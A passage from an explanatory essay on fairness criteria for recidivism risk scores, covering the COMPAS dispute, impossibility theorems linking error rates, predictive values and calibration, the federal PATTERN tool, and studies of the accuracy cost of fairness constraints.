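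The rates match because the policed group would otherwise have had fewer arrests than other people, and heavy policing raised its arrests to the same level. An auditor who compared only flags, outcomes and group membership would find nothing wrong. This is a version of the limit that Hardt and colleagues proved for every criterion that uses only those three variables. The example also shows that satisfying both group criteria does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, even when the base rates are equal.

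### Changing what the score predicts

Kusner and colleagues suggest a way to resolve the related conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values, and their argument also applies here. They think that when race and the recorded outcome Y are associated and share no hidden causes, the problem is that race affects Y. A court should therefore base its decisions on the closest quantity to Y that race does not cause, rather than on Y itself. In the causal model this quantity is independent of race, so its base rate is the same in every group and the conflict between parity and equalised odds disappears.

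Under this proposal, the court can no longer check its errors against recorded events. It can observe whether someone was rearrested, but it has to rely on the causal model to estimate whether they would have been rearrested under different policing. If the model is wrong, the calculated error rates may be equal while the true ones differ. Measured against actual arrests, the error rates would still be unequal whenever the score was informative and satisfied parity and the groups had different base rates. The proposal is attractive when there is good evidence that arrests misrepresent conduct, but a court that needs to predict actual arrests still has to choose between the criteria.

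### When the conflicts disappear

Four special cases remove some or all of these conflicts. "Can hold" means an informative score may meet the criterion but does not have to.

| Special case | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Can hold, together with equalised odds | Can hold | Not guaranteed, as the policing table shows |
| Perfect prediction | Fails if base rates differ | Holds, as does equalised odds | Fails if the attribute changes anyone's outcome |
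| The same decision for everyone, or a lottery with the same odds for everyone | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The attribute has no effect on the outcome and is unconfounded | Holds for a score based only on background factors | Holds for the same score | Holds for the same score |

The last case also assumes that the data have no selection bias. The red car example is an instance of this case, and Kusner and colleagues note that the regression that includes race satisfies all three criteria. It would also satisfy equalised odds, because neither aggressiveness nor accidents are related to race in this example. The rule about under-25s shows why this case requires race to be unconfounded.

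A lottery counts as counterfactually fair because the definition compares a person's chances of each prediction, not the actual result of the draw. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition that required the prediction itself to be the same, which a lottery with a separate draw for the counterfactual person would fail. They kept the weaker version, partly because they were unsure whether such randomness should count as unfair.

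The 12-point gap in base rates rules out the first case for the Broward data. It also rules out the last, because the base rates would differ only by chance if the attribute were unconfounded and had no effect on arrests. COMPAS misclassifies about a third of defendants, so it is far from perfect prediction. The county could make the same decision for everyone or hold a lottery, but neither would require a risk score.

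## Why did two analyses of the same COMPAS data reach opposite verdicts?

In 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe examined the same Broward defendants and disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased against black people. They mostly agreed on the numbers but used different measures of fairness. ProPublica compared error rates, which must be the same in every group to satisfy equalised odds. Northpointe compared positive predictive values. Predictive parity requires these to be the same in every group, so that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group a defendant belongs to.

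### The charge and the reply

ProPublica published its article in May under a subheading that called the software "biased against blacks". Its main evidence was the gap in error rates. COMPAS had flagged 44.8% of the black defendants who were not rearrested but 23.5% of the white ones, and it had missed a larger share of the white defendants who were rearrested.

To see whether other differences between the races explained the gap in scores, ProPublica fitted a regression that controlled for sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later arrest. It reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. That figure is for the model's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 charged with a felony, with no prior offences or later arrest. His predicted chance of such a score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. So something other than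 those five features raised black defendants' scores, but it need not have been race itself, because COMPAS also uses information that the regression left out.

Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge. It argued mainly that a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for both races, since 63.0% of flagged black defendants and 59.1% of flagged white defendants were rearrested. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

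The best argument for Northpointe's measure is that a judge knows whether a defendant was flagged but not whether the defendant will be rearrested. If the rearrest rate of flagged people differed greatly by race, the judge would have a reason to treat the same flag differently for black and white defendants.

In July ProPublica replied that, among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

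Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants with no new arrest equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added ten months, black defendants in this group would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants. The calculation does not apply to tools that direct help to high-risk people, because a flag may benefit them.

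ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* twice confuses ProPublica's own measure with Northpointe's. It describes 45% as the share of flagged black defendants who were misclassified, but that share is 37%. It also notes that the likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) is lower for black defendants, and wrongly concludes that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than black defendants. In the data, 59.1% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63.0% of black defendants.

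A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest, and black defendants started from higher odds. Their odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by their likelihood ratio of 1.61 gives 1.70, or a 63% chance of rearrest. White defendants started from odds of 0.65, and multiplying by their likelihood ratio of 2.23 gives 1.45, or a 59% chance. The flag was less informative about black defendants, but because their base rate was higher, those who were flagged were still slightly more likely to be rearrested than flagged white defendants.

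### A test of calibration

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published that September, tested COMPAS for a third property, calibration. A score is calibrated in their sense if people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. They used 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and found these rearrest rates:

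| COMPAS label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

They then predicted rearrest from each defendant's age, sex and COMPAS score (1 to 10), and found that adding race did not improve the prediction. The odds of rearrest were 1.09 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants of the same age, sex and score, a difference that was not statistically significant. The odds also rose with the score at the same pace in both groups. The AUC was 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias by the standards used for educational and psychological tests.

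Chance would not easily explain the six-point difference among people labelled low. But that label covers four grades, and white defendants' scores were bunched towards the bottom of the scale, so each grade could still be calibrated.

Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because one group's flagged members may have higher scores than another's. In this sample, 46% of flagged black defendants had a high score, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants. If people of both races were rearrested at the same rates, 55% for medium scores and 75% for high ones, the positive predictive values would be 64% for black defendants and 61% for white defendants. About half of the actual gap of five or six points can therefore come from the different mix of medium and high scores.

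Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a criticism of Broward County more than of ProPublica, which tested the scale on the people the county was using it for. They also objected to ProPublica's decision to reduce three risk levels to a yes-or-no prediction. But when they recalculated the error rates, the gap remained. The false positive rates were 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants when medium and high scores counted as flags, and 14% and 5% when only high scores did.

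The evidence that COMPAS was roughly calibrated is good, but calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. A score that gave every black defendant a 51.4% risk and every white defendant a 39.4% risk would be perfectly calibrated in the Broward data. It would also depend on race alone, and a court that flagged anyone above 50% would flag every black defendant and no white ones. COMPAS is much better because it distinguishes between members of the same race, but calibration doesn't measure that difference.

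### The equation that connects the two sides

Chouldechova showed that the rates in the dispute cannot vary independently. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value and FNR its false negative rate. In a group of N people:

1. The number rearrested is pN. The court flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes (1 − FNR)pN correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags and wrong flags are a share 1 − PPV. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one.
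3. The number of wrong flags is (1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

ProPublica's counts give these values:

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p / (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
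| Product, the false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The equation is true of any table of predictions and outcomes, so the match is not evidence about COMPAS. The equation is useful for showing what would happen if some of the rates changed.

Suppose Northpointe redesigned COMPAS so that both races had a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.37, roughly the figures for all defendants together. The last two factors would then multiply to 0.403 for everyone. The false positive rate would be 1.059 × 0.403 = 43% for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.403 = 26% for white ones. This gap of 17 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

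Whatever values the two races shared, the black false positive rate would be 1.059 / 0.649 = 1.63 times the white one. Correcting ProPublica's follow-up mistake lowers both base rates but raises this ratio to about 1.8. The one exception is a score that never wrongly flags anyone, because both false positive rates are then zero.

Predictive parity therefore conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. It does not conflict with equal opportunity alone, because the false negative rates can differ between the groups, but satisfying both can produce a result that few people on either side of the dispute were asking for. If both races had a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a false positive rate of 23.5%, the court would flag 35% of the black defendants who are later rearrested and 57% of the white ones. It would flag 29% of all black defendants and 37% of all white defendants, although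 the black base rate is higher.

### The same conflict for probabilities

Chouldechova's equation applies to a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share z of the people given probability z have the outcome.
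- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

Together, the two balance conditions are a version of equalised odds that compares average scores instead of error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

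The proof starts by adding up scores. If 100 people in a group each get a score of 0.3, their scores total 30, and calibration means that 30 of them will have the outcome. The same holds for every other score, so the scores in a group of N people add up to the number who have the outcome, pN.

Now let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. The total can also be written in terms of these averages, so

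(1 − p)N · x + pN · y = pN, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p / (1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − y is zero, which makes y = 1 and x = 0. Scores can only range from 0 to 1, so everyone who has the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

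With Broward's base rates, a calibrated score that averaged 60% among rearrested defendants of each race would average 42% among black defendants who were not rearrested and 26% among white defendants who were not.

Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if all three hold to within a small relative error ε, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The smaller ε is, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the prediction to perfect.

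Suppose a score for the Broward defendants is exactly calibrated and has the same average among rearrested people of both races. That average would have to be at least 88% for the two races' averages among people who were not rearrested to be within five percentage points of each other. If each COMPAS label is replaced by the rearrest rate of the people of that race who received it, the average is far lower, at 55% for rearrested black defendants and 45% for rearrested white defendants.

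The first step of the proof also shows that a calibrated score cannot satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ. The score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so its distribution cannot be the same in both groups. If race is unconfounded, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so the score cannot be counterfactually fair either.

The two theorems overlap, but each covers cases the other does not. Chouldechova assumes less about a score, requiring only that flagged people be rearrested at the same rate in both groups, whereas calibration with two labels would require this of people labelled low as well. A court that never flagged anyone wrongly but missed half of future arrestees in each group would satisfy predictive parity and have equal error rates. Its labels would not be calibrated, because 35% of the black defendants labelled low would be rearrested,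 compared with 25% of the white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues cover scores with any number of values and do not need a threshold. Their result also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

### What the theorems leave open

Northpointe was right that when base rates differ, equal predictive values produce unequal error rates. ProPublica's finding was therefore not evidence of careless design, and no adjustment to the score could have fully satisfied both sides. This defence leaves three issues unresolved.

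The size of the gap between the two races' false positive rates depends on how well the score predicts. If both races had a positive predictive value of 0.80 and a false negative rate of 0.20, the false positive rates would be 21% and 13%. The ratio between them would still be 1.63, but the gap would be 8 percentage points instead of 17.

The ratio in the real data was larger than 1.63, because COMPAS also missed fewer future arrests among black defendants. When medium and high scores both counted as flags, the black false positive rate was 1.9 times the white one. When only high scores counted, it was nearly three times as high in Flores and colleagues' data, although base rates alone would have required a ratio of only 1.7. This excess does not prove mistreatment either, since applying the same threshold to everybody can produce unequal error rates.

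The theorems also take the base rates as given. Flores and colleagues write that racial differences in rearrest reflect the behaviour of defendants "and the criminal justice system". If unequal policing raises one group's arrest rate, it contributes to the gap in error rates that the equation makes unavoidable.

The algebra does not give predictive parity priority either. Someone who starts from equal error rates can use the same equation to show that unequal predictive values follow naturally. The equalised-odds rule calculated earlier for Broward gave predictive values of 63.0% and 51.0%. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to handle such conflicts.

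### PATTERN, a later tool

The federal prison system offers a test of whether the Broward pattern recurs. The First Step Act of 2018 required it to adopt a risk assessment, which became PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. PATTERN adds up points for items such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and prison programmes, and places each person in one of four risk categories. Each sex has its own two scales, one predicting any recidivism and the other violent recidivism. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes, and can earn 15 if they are in the minimum or low category on both scales.

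The Act also requires annual reviews. As of January 2026, the newest PATTERN review listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It follows 40,293 people released in the year ending September 2019. Recidivism means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. A medium or high risk category counts as a flag.

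Each cell in the table below gives the figure for Black people, then the one for white people. The last column gives what the false positive rates would be, by Chouldechova's equation, if both races had the tool's overall positive predictive value and false negative rate.

| Tool | Base rate | Positive predictive value | False negative rate | False positive rate | False positive rate if the other two were equal |
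|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Broward | 51%, 39% | 63%, 59% | 28%, 48% | 45%, 23% | 43%, 26% |
| PATTERN, men, any recidivism | 50%, 43% | 66%, 72% | 23%, 37% | 41%, 19% | 33%, 25% |
| PATTERN, men, violent recidivism | 25%, 13% | 36%, 27% | 19%, 28% | 47%, 29% | 55%, 25% |
| PATTERN, women, any recidivism | 27%, 34% | 54%, 63% | 57%, 64% | 13%, 11% | 8%, 12% |

Among men, with any recidivism as the outcome, the gap in false positive rates is 22 points, almost the same as in Broward. But Northpointe's defence does not work here, because predictive parity fails too. Flagged Black men were less likely to reoffend than flagged white men, so this failure also disadvantages Black men. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the gap would be only about 8 points.

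PATTERN is not calibrated for Black men either. The National Institute of Justice found that they were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and that this overprediction had grown since the previous reviews.

This makes the conflict between criteria less pressing for PATTERN than for COMPAS. If the prison system raised the threshold for Black men, their false positive rate would fall and their false negative rate would rise, at first bringing both closer to the rates for white men. Their positive predictive value would probably also rise towards that of white men at first, since men in the high category reoffend more often than men in the medium one. In Broward, a higher threshold for Black defendants would have widened the gap in predictive values, because theirs was already higher.

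The Broward pattern is clearer on the violent recidivism scale. Flagged Black men reoffend more often than flagged white men, yet Black men who do not reoffend are also more likely to have been flagged than white men who do not reoffend. The base rates differ so much that equalising the other two rates would widen the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 30.

Base rates cannot explain the result for women. Black women reoffended less often than white women, so equal predictive values and false negative rates would have given them a lower false positive rate, but theirs was two percentage points higher. A difference that small could be due to chance. The overprediction behind it is clearer, since Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score.

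The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reconviction instead of rearrest, which the National Institute of Justice thinks might reduce some of these differences. The change could help if arrests are a biased record of crime, but it is less clear that it would correct the overprediction for Black men and women, which appears even when rearrest is the measure.

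On the scale for any recidivism, Native American men and Black men had the same false positive rate, 41%, but PATTERN underpredicted the risk of Native American men. They were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and 83% of those flagged reoffended. Their false positive rate was high because their base rate of reoffending was 72%. An auditor could not tell from the false positive rates alone that PATTERN overstates the risk of Black men and understates that of Native American men.

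## How much must be given up in practice?

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but a court or a bank would usually accept rates that differ by a few percentage points. They care about how much accuracy or safety they would lose with each step towards equality. Hardt and colleagues estimated how much each criterion would cost a lender. For courts, the best-known early estimate comes from Broward County.

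### An early estimate for Broward

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked how much public safety the county would lose by meeting a fairness criterion when it decides whom to detain before trial. Here Y = 1 means a rearrest for a violent crime within two years, and d(X) is the chance of detaining someone with features X. The county wants to maximise

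E[Y · d(X)] − c · E[d(X)],

where E means the average over all defendants. The first term is the share of defendants whose violent crimes detention prevents. The second is the share detained, multiplied by c, the cost of one detention measured in violent crimes. If p(X) is a person's risk, the whole expression equals E[d(X) · (p(X) − c)], so a detention is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds c. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is therefore a single threshold, c, for everybody.

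Demographic parity requires the county to detain an equal share of each race. Under that constraint, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people within each race, which means using separate risk thresholds if the two races' distributions of risk differ.

Equal opportunity also leads to separate thresholds, but the proof takes more work. Suppose a rule has equal false positive rates but detains some low-risk people of one race while releasing riskier people of the same race. Most low-risk people would not offend, so releasing a few of them lowers the false positive rate by more than detaining the same number of high-risk people raises it. The county can then detain extra high-risk people until the false positive rate is back where it started, and so prevent more crime. It can no longer improve the rule this way only when it detains everyone above some threshold for that race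 and nobody below it. Since the false positive rate ends up unchanged, the argument also works when the law only limits the gap between the races.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied these rules to 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They trained their own risk model without race, which had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. They fixed the share detained at 30%, because COMPAS rated about that share as medium or high risk for violence, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. With a single threshold, the county would detain 40% of black and 18% of white defendants, and the false positive rates would be 32% and 14%. Meeting a criterion changed the results as follows:

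| Criterion | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal opportunity | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are percentages of a fairly small number. The detention figures and the violent rearrest rates given earlier, 21% for black and 12% for white defendants, suggest that about 63 of every 1,000 defendants would be released and rearrested for violence under the single threshold. Demographic parity would add about six. To achieve it, the county would detain 51 people it would otherwise release, and release 51 riskier people instead.

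The estimate assumes that every violent crime does the same harm and every detention imposes the same burden, and it leaves out long-term effects on families and neighbourhoods. It also uses arrests to measure crime, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that policing distorts arrests for serious violence less than arrests for minor offences. The figures are averages for one county, without margins of error.

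Equal base rates would not remove this trade-off. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, a court that applies a single high threshold will detain a larger share of that group.

Tolerating part of the gap in detention rates avoids a disproportionately large share of the increase in violent crime. The first people the county swaps are just above and just below the threshold, so they are almost equally risky and swapping them hardly affects crime. Each further swap involves a larger difference in risk. If defendants are spread fairly evenly around the threshold, the total increase in crime grows roughly with the square of the reduction in the gap. Halving the gap would then raise violent crime by 2 or 3%, about a quarter of the 9% increase from closing it.

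### Programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a more cheerful conclusion from four programmes that have too little money to help everyone:

| Programme | Selected by the model | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
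| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Properties likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Pupil support, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out | Pupils who are old for their grade, and others |
| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer schools and others |

The first three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth was an exercise on public data. In all four, being selected brings help, so equal opportunity means the model finds the same share of those in need in each group (the true positive rate). Rodolfa and colleagues chose a threshold for each group that equalised these rates while keeping the list the same length. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

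Before the adjustment, the models in the Kansas programme were 50% more likely to identify a person in need if that person was white, and the disparity among pupils in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities and changed the positive predictive value, the share of those selected who were at risk, by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

Much of the apparent disagreement with the Broward study comes from the choice of measure. By the rough calculation above, about 35% of the people detained under Broward's single threshold would otherwise have been rearrested for violence. Equal opportunity would lower this to about 34%, and demographic parity to about 33%. An increase of 7% in violent crime and a loss of about 1.5 points in positive predictive value are therefore two measures of the same result. This result is still somewhat worse than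 in the four programmes, and a missed violent crime does more harm than an unreviewed crowdfunding request.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why fairness required giving up so little. First, the programmes select few people. El Salvador's list holds about 3% of the pupils, whereas 30% of defendants were detained in the Broward study. People at risk are common near the top of a ranking, so shifting a group's threshold slightly adds enough of them to close the gap. Second, the models may predict about equally well for each group. Neither explanation has much direct support yet. In the Kansas data, fairness required giving up almost nothing at every list length they tried. That is encouraging for such programmes, but it doesn't show that short lists are the reason.

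### Meeting several criteria approximately

The four programmes had to meet only one criterion, and no impossibility theorem rules that out. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Possibility of Fairness* when several criteria can nearly hold at once. They began with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy, and allowed each to differ between two groups by at most γ.

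If the two error rates are the same in both groups, the gap in accuracy equals the gap in base rates, g, multiplied by the difference between the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Letting the error rates vary by γ as well can offset another γ of that gap. All three limits can therefore hold if the false positive and false negative rates are within 2γ/g of each other. As a share of all possible pairs of error rates, this comes to

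4γ/g − 4γ²/g²,

as long as 2γ is no larger than g. For Broward's base-rate gap of 12.1 points, a tolerance of one point leaves 30% of the pairs, and a tolerance of five points leaves 97%. Many of these pairs describe useless classifiers, so the formula shows how little the criteria conflict, not how well a model could predict.

Replacing accuracy with the positive predictive value, as in the COMPAS dispute, makes the algebra harder, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions on a grid instead. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many solutions remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

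Broward could reach near-equality with its existing labels. If the county cleared 35% of flagged black defendants at random and changed nothing for white defendants, it would get these rates:

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

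Every gap is below six points, so demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all roughly hold. Correcting ProPublica's follow-up mistake would widen the predictive parity gap to about six points. Narrowing the gaps this way would give low-risk labels to 479 more people who would be rearrested and 282 more who would not, lowering the share of correct labels from 65.1% to 61.9%. The county could probably do better by using the scores to decide whom to move to the low-risk group.

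Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real data sets covering 16 prediction tasks. For each task, they asked a computer to find a set of people that nearly equalised all three rates, with 30% of those selected being errors. These are some of the results:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people that can be selected |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam, urban and rural pupils | 28%, 40% | 5–90% |
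| Long commute, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes, men and women | 45%, 90% | 5–10% |
| German exam, urban and rural pupils | 9%, 27% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, girls and boys | 4%, 11% | None |

Near-equality was generally easier to reach when the groups' base rates were close to each other and to 50%. The Ukrainian exam data did not reach it, despite a gap of only six percentage points, because so few pupils had the outcome. Dividing people into smaller groups, for example by race and sex together, can widen the largest gap but cannot narrow it.

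The experiment is weak evidence about real models because the computer chose the set using everyone's actual outcome, while a real model has to select people using only their features. A tolerance measured in percentage points is also easier to meet when few people can be selected. If a programme selects 5% of each group and half of each group has the outcome, neither false positive rate can exceed 10%, so the gap between them is small even if one rate is twice the other. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratios.

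### What a checklist cannot certify

Even if several criteria can nearly hold at once, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that checking any finite list of them cannot prove a model fair. The title refers to the game's slogan about catching them all.

Suppose everyone in one group has two prior arrests, while half of another group has none and the other half has four. The averages match, but the shares with three or more arrests do not. An auditor could add that share to the list of checks, but another pair of groups could match on both measures and differ in some other way. By the theorem, if two groups' features are distributed differently and pass every check on a finite list, they will fail some check that is not on it.

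The proof represents each group by a vector with infinitely many coordinates, built so that two groups have the same vector only if their features have the same distribution. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and two groups pass it if the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to that direction. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so the difference can be perpendicular to all of them without being zero. The groups would then fail a criterion in the direction of the difference itself.

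This applies to two groups whose features can take infinitely many values. Matsui Smola and Smola extend it to error rates and calibration by comparing the relevant distributions, but they leave out causal criteria. If a score takes only a few values, a few comparisons are enough. COMPAS has ten grades, so comparing the share of each race that receives each of nine grades would establish whether the scores satisfy demographic parity at every threshold.

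The theorem sets a very high standard for fairness, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Two groups with different ages would fail some check even if the court ignored age. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. An auditor with good reason to care about particular error rates can still check them.

Their result on approximate fairness is more useful to a court. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in flag rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group

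|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / (gap in base rates).

The left side is the predictive signal, which measures how much the flags depend on the outcome. A court that wants a signal of 30 points must accept combined unfairness (ε + ρ) of at least 1.5 points if base rates differ by 5 points, and at least 12 if they differ by 40. In the COMPAS sample, base rates differ by 13.2 points, so the minimum is 4. ProPublica's counts give a combined figure of about 45, so the difference in base rates accounts for little of COMPAS's unfairness by this measure. However, the bound does not include predictive parity, which a court might give up to reduce the other gaps.

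Rules with equal error rates can reach this limit, but only up to a certain level of signal. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much signal these rules can keep on COMPAS and two income datasets, using ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, the harder-to-predict group kept as much signal under equal error rates as any threshold on the score could give it. Any further signal came from predicting the easier group more accurately.

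### What a standard tool delivers

The best possible rule may be unavailable to an organisation that buys its software. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tested what happens when a developer attaches Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to ordinary models. Its eight evaluations cover COMPAS, income, bar exam results, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, school marks, and a benchmark that turned out to use the same bar exam data.

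The study trained three kinds of model for each of eight evaluations. It applied the tool to all three kinds in five evaluations and to two kinds in the other three evaluations, for a total of 21 models. It chose thresholds to satisfy either demographic parity or equalised odds. The study measured the largest gap in flag rates between any two groups before and after enforcing demographic parity. This gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points, and widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5.

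Most of the failures with large gaps were due to measurement problems. For one COMPAS model, the gap seemed to widen from 55 to 71 points, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the gap narrowed from 39 to 19 points, and 13 of the 14 cases improved. The remaining case was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) used to predict school marks. It had practically memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on those data worked badly for new pupils. Choosing them on separate data cut its gap from 24 points to less than 1.

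The evidence of harm is weaker than the count suggests. Two of the three near-fair cases that got worse were farm-loan models, whose gaps grew from about 1 point to between 2 and 3, and the third worsened by a tenth of a point. Checking that a gap exists before correcting it would be sensible, but four cases are too few to establish a cutoff.

The study could calculate the loss of accuracy for five evaluations. It was at most 3.5 points for COMPAS and income, 7 to 13 points for health care, and 1 to 16 points for the bar exam, depending on the model. These losses come partly from a change in thresholds as well as from fairness. The original models used a default threshold, while the tool set thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The study did not measure this effect separately.

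In consumer lending, one model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. Overall, it predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, while 20% actually defaulted. The tool nearly equalised the rates, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. A lender that looked only at the ratio would miss that it was now turning away far more people.

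For COMPAS, the correction sacrificed little but achieved only partial fairness. The gaps between the larger racial groups were still 16 to 20 points afterward.

### When causal criteria cost everything

Counterfactual fairness can require giving up far more. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* argues that policies meeting causal fairness criteria are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another feasible policy that every decision maker would prefer.

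Its main example is a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. The decision makers all want to admit students who will graduate, but they differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting members of a disadvantaged group. Unless a policy admits applicants above a threshold set for each group, there is another policy that all of them would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal criterion produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some policy that used such thresholds.

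Counterfactual fairness did worst, because it required a lottery with the same odds for everyone. Some applicant has the highest chance of admission, and the criterion makes this chance equal to the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does. So if the applicant might have had any test score, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance. Each member of the first group must then match an average of those chances, which is also the maximum. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still could not use test scores.

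The lottery result depends on the effect of race varying from person to person. If belonging to one group lowered everyone's score by exactly ten points, the college could set that group's threshold ten points lower and satisfy the criterion. The invented policing example worked this way, since X − 2A removed exactly the two arrests that policing added. So did the law school model Fair Add, whose error was only about 5% higher than the full model's. Counterfactual fairness can therefore remove anywhere from a little to all of a prediction's usefulness, depending on how much the effect varies, and the data alone are not enough to determine that variation.

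The broader theorem requires decision makers to agree on which applicants are worth admitting and to rank applicants within a group in the same order. The value they place on applicants must also vary smoothly, a condition that a court using only COMPAS's ten grades would not meet. Exceptions then require an exact coincidence in the data. The paper proves a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the argument does not depend on causation. One threshold per group usually cannot equalise both error rates.

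Someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admission through a biased test can object that the theorem compares policies only on graduates and diversity, with no weight on removing that effect for its own sake. This objection has some force against the general theorem, but it is harder to defend a lottery that ignores everything the test reveals about preparation, especially if the disadvantaged group would win more places under another policy. The theorem also requires exact fairness. Russell and colleagues found that allowing small changes in predictions let their COMPAS classifiers do significantly better than giving everybody the same score.

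## Which criterion should a recidivism score meet?

Whether a criterion is worth its cost depends on what it protects, and in court the three criteria protect people from different wrongs.

Equal opportunity protects people who would not be rearrested. They can lose a job or a home if they are jailed to prevent a crime they were never going to commit, and it is worse if this happens mostly to one race. Among Broward defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Longer criminal records do not fully explain this gap, since the odds were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

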